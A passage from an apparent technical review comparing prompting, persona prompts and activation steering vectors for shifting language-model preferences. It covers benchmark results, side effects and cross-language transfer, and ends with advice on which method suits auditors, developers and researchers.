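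The method is weaker on exact instructions about format. For these, prompting worked better than any form of steering in two of four models, including Gemma-2-9B, where prompting succeeded 86% of the time and the best steering method 72%. Combining a prompt with a vector raised Gemma-2-9B's success rate to 93% with almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral-7B, adding a vector to the prompt raised success from 62% to 86%, but lowered coherence by six points out of 100. The training also needs prompts that work. If post-training has made a model ignore requests to take another view, there may be few successful answers to imitate.

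Yang and colleagues then tested 23 methods on the same two models to measure the side effects of such gains on knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, safety and other abilities. No steering method produced more of the concept than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The method by Heyman and Vandeputte raised the concept score of Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2, but it worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range. That average weights eleven measures equally, so a user who doesn't need the model to do mathematics might judge the trade-off differently.

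The differences between the methods grew when the researchers tested Gemma-2-2B in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with interventions built in English. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, the method by Heyman and Vandeputte kept 92% and difference-of-means vectors kept 46%. Answers usually still expressed the concept, but many steered answers became less relevant or less fluent.

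Benchmarks such as AxBench test whether a method can make a model express a concept, which a user can simply request in a prompt. A preference between two tasks is harder to put into words, so prompting's lead on AxBench is only weak evidence that it is also better at shifting choices. In at least one case, a steering vector has controlled a model's choices almost completely.

### The methods side by side

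| | Context framing | Persona prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The prompt, so it works on closed models | The prompt, so it works on closed models | The activations, so open weights or the developer's own access |
| Precision | Low for a single sentence, better with a varying number of examples | Low, with sudden jumps between graded instructions | High within a limited range, and able to target one option |
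| Side effects | Can change factual answers along with preferences | Can reduce recall and change unrelated judgments | Repetition, invented facts and lost abilities, mostly at high strength |
| Dependence on task | High, even between kinds of writing job | Predictable on new questions in one model, much less so in another model | High, with frequent losses on new tasks and in new languages |
| Evidence of reliability | Large experiments on choices, including recent closed models, with many backfires | Many studies, but often of small models or of accuracy rather than preferences | Near-complete control of choices in Gemma-3-27B, almost none in a Qwen pilot |

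### Which method for which purpose

An auditor testing a model before release should start with context framings, because they resemble what the model will meet in use. The framings should be realistic and try to shift the model's preferences in both directions, and the results should be reported in log-odds. Two models that choose a dangerous option 1% and 0.1% of the time may both look safe, but the first needs a shift of only 4.6 in log-odds to reach an even split, while the second needs 6.9. The audit should also include persona prompts, since users will write them. Steering is a useful stress test because the wording of the prompt doesn't reveal the test. But a failure under steering is harder to interpret, because ordinary prompts may never put the model in that state.

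People who simulate voters or customers will usually want persona prompts, checked against the answers of real people. Whether concept leakage is a problem depends on what they want to learn. A real investor who hates risk probably also thinks differently about index funds, so a persona that changes both may be more lifelike than a vector that changes only the attitude to risk. But an economist who wants to isolate the effect of risk aversion on a decision needs other beliefs to stay the same, so a calibrated vector is the better tool. The economist should still include choices that risk aversion shouldn't affect, to check for leakage.

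A developer who wants an assistant to respect a user's preferences should start with a prompt. A prompt needs few resources, the user can read and correct it, and it damages the model's other abilities less than a steering vector does. If the model follows the prompt too weakly, adding a vector at low strength is a sensible next step. Steering several preferences at once is harder because the vectors interfere with each other, and the developer has to test the combination in every language and task the assistant will handle.

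Researchers need steering to study mechanisms, because it changes one part of the computation while the text stays the same. They also use prompts, both to create the contrasts from which they build vectors and to test whether a proposed preference direction follows the model's choices when a persona changes them. The additive formula predicts that the combined log-odds shift from a persona and a vector will equal the sum of their separate shifts. A researcher could measure each shift separately, apply both methods together, and look for choices where the total differs from the sum. Those choices would show where the two methods act on the same part of the computation, or where one of them has pushed the model beyond the range in which the formula holds.
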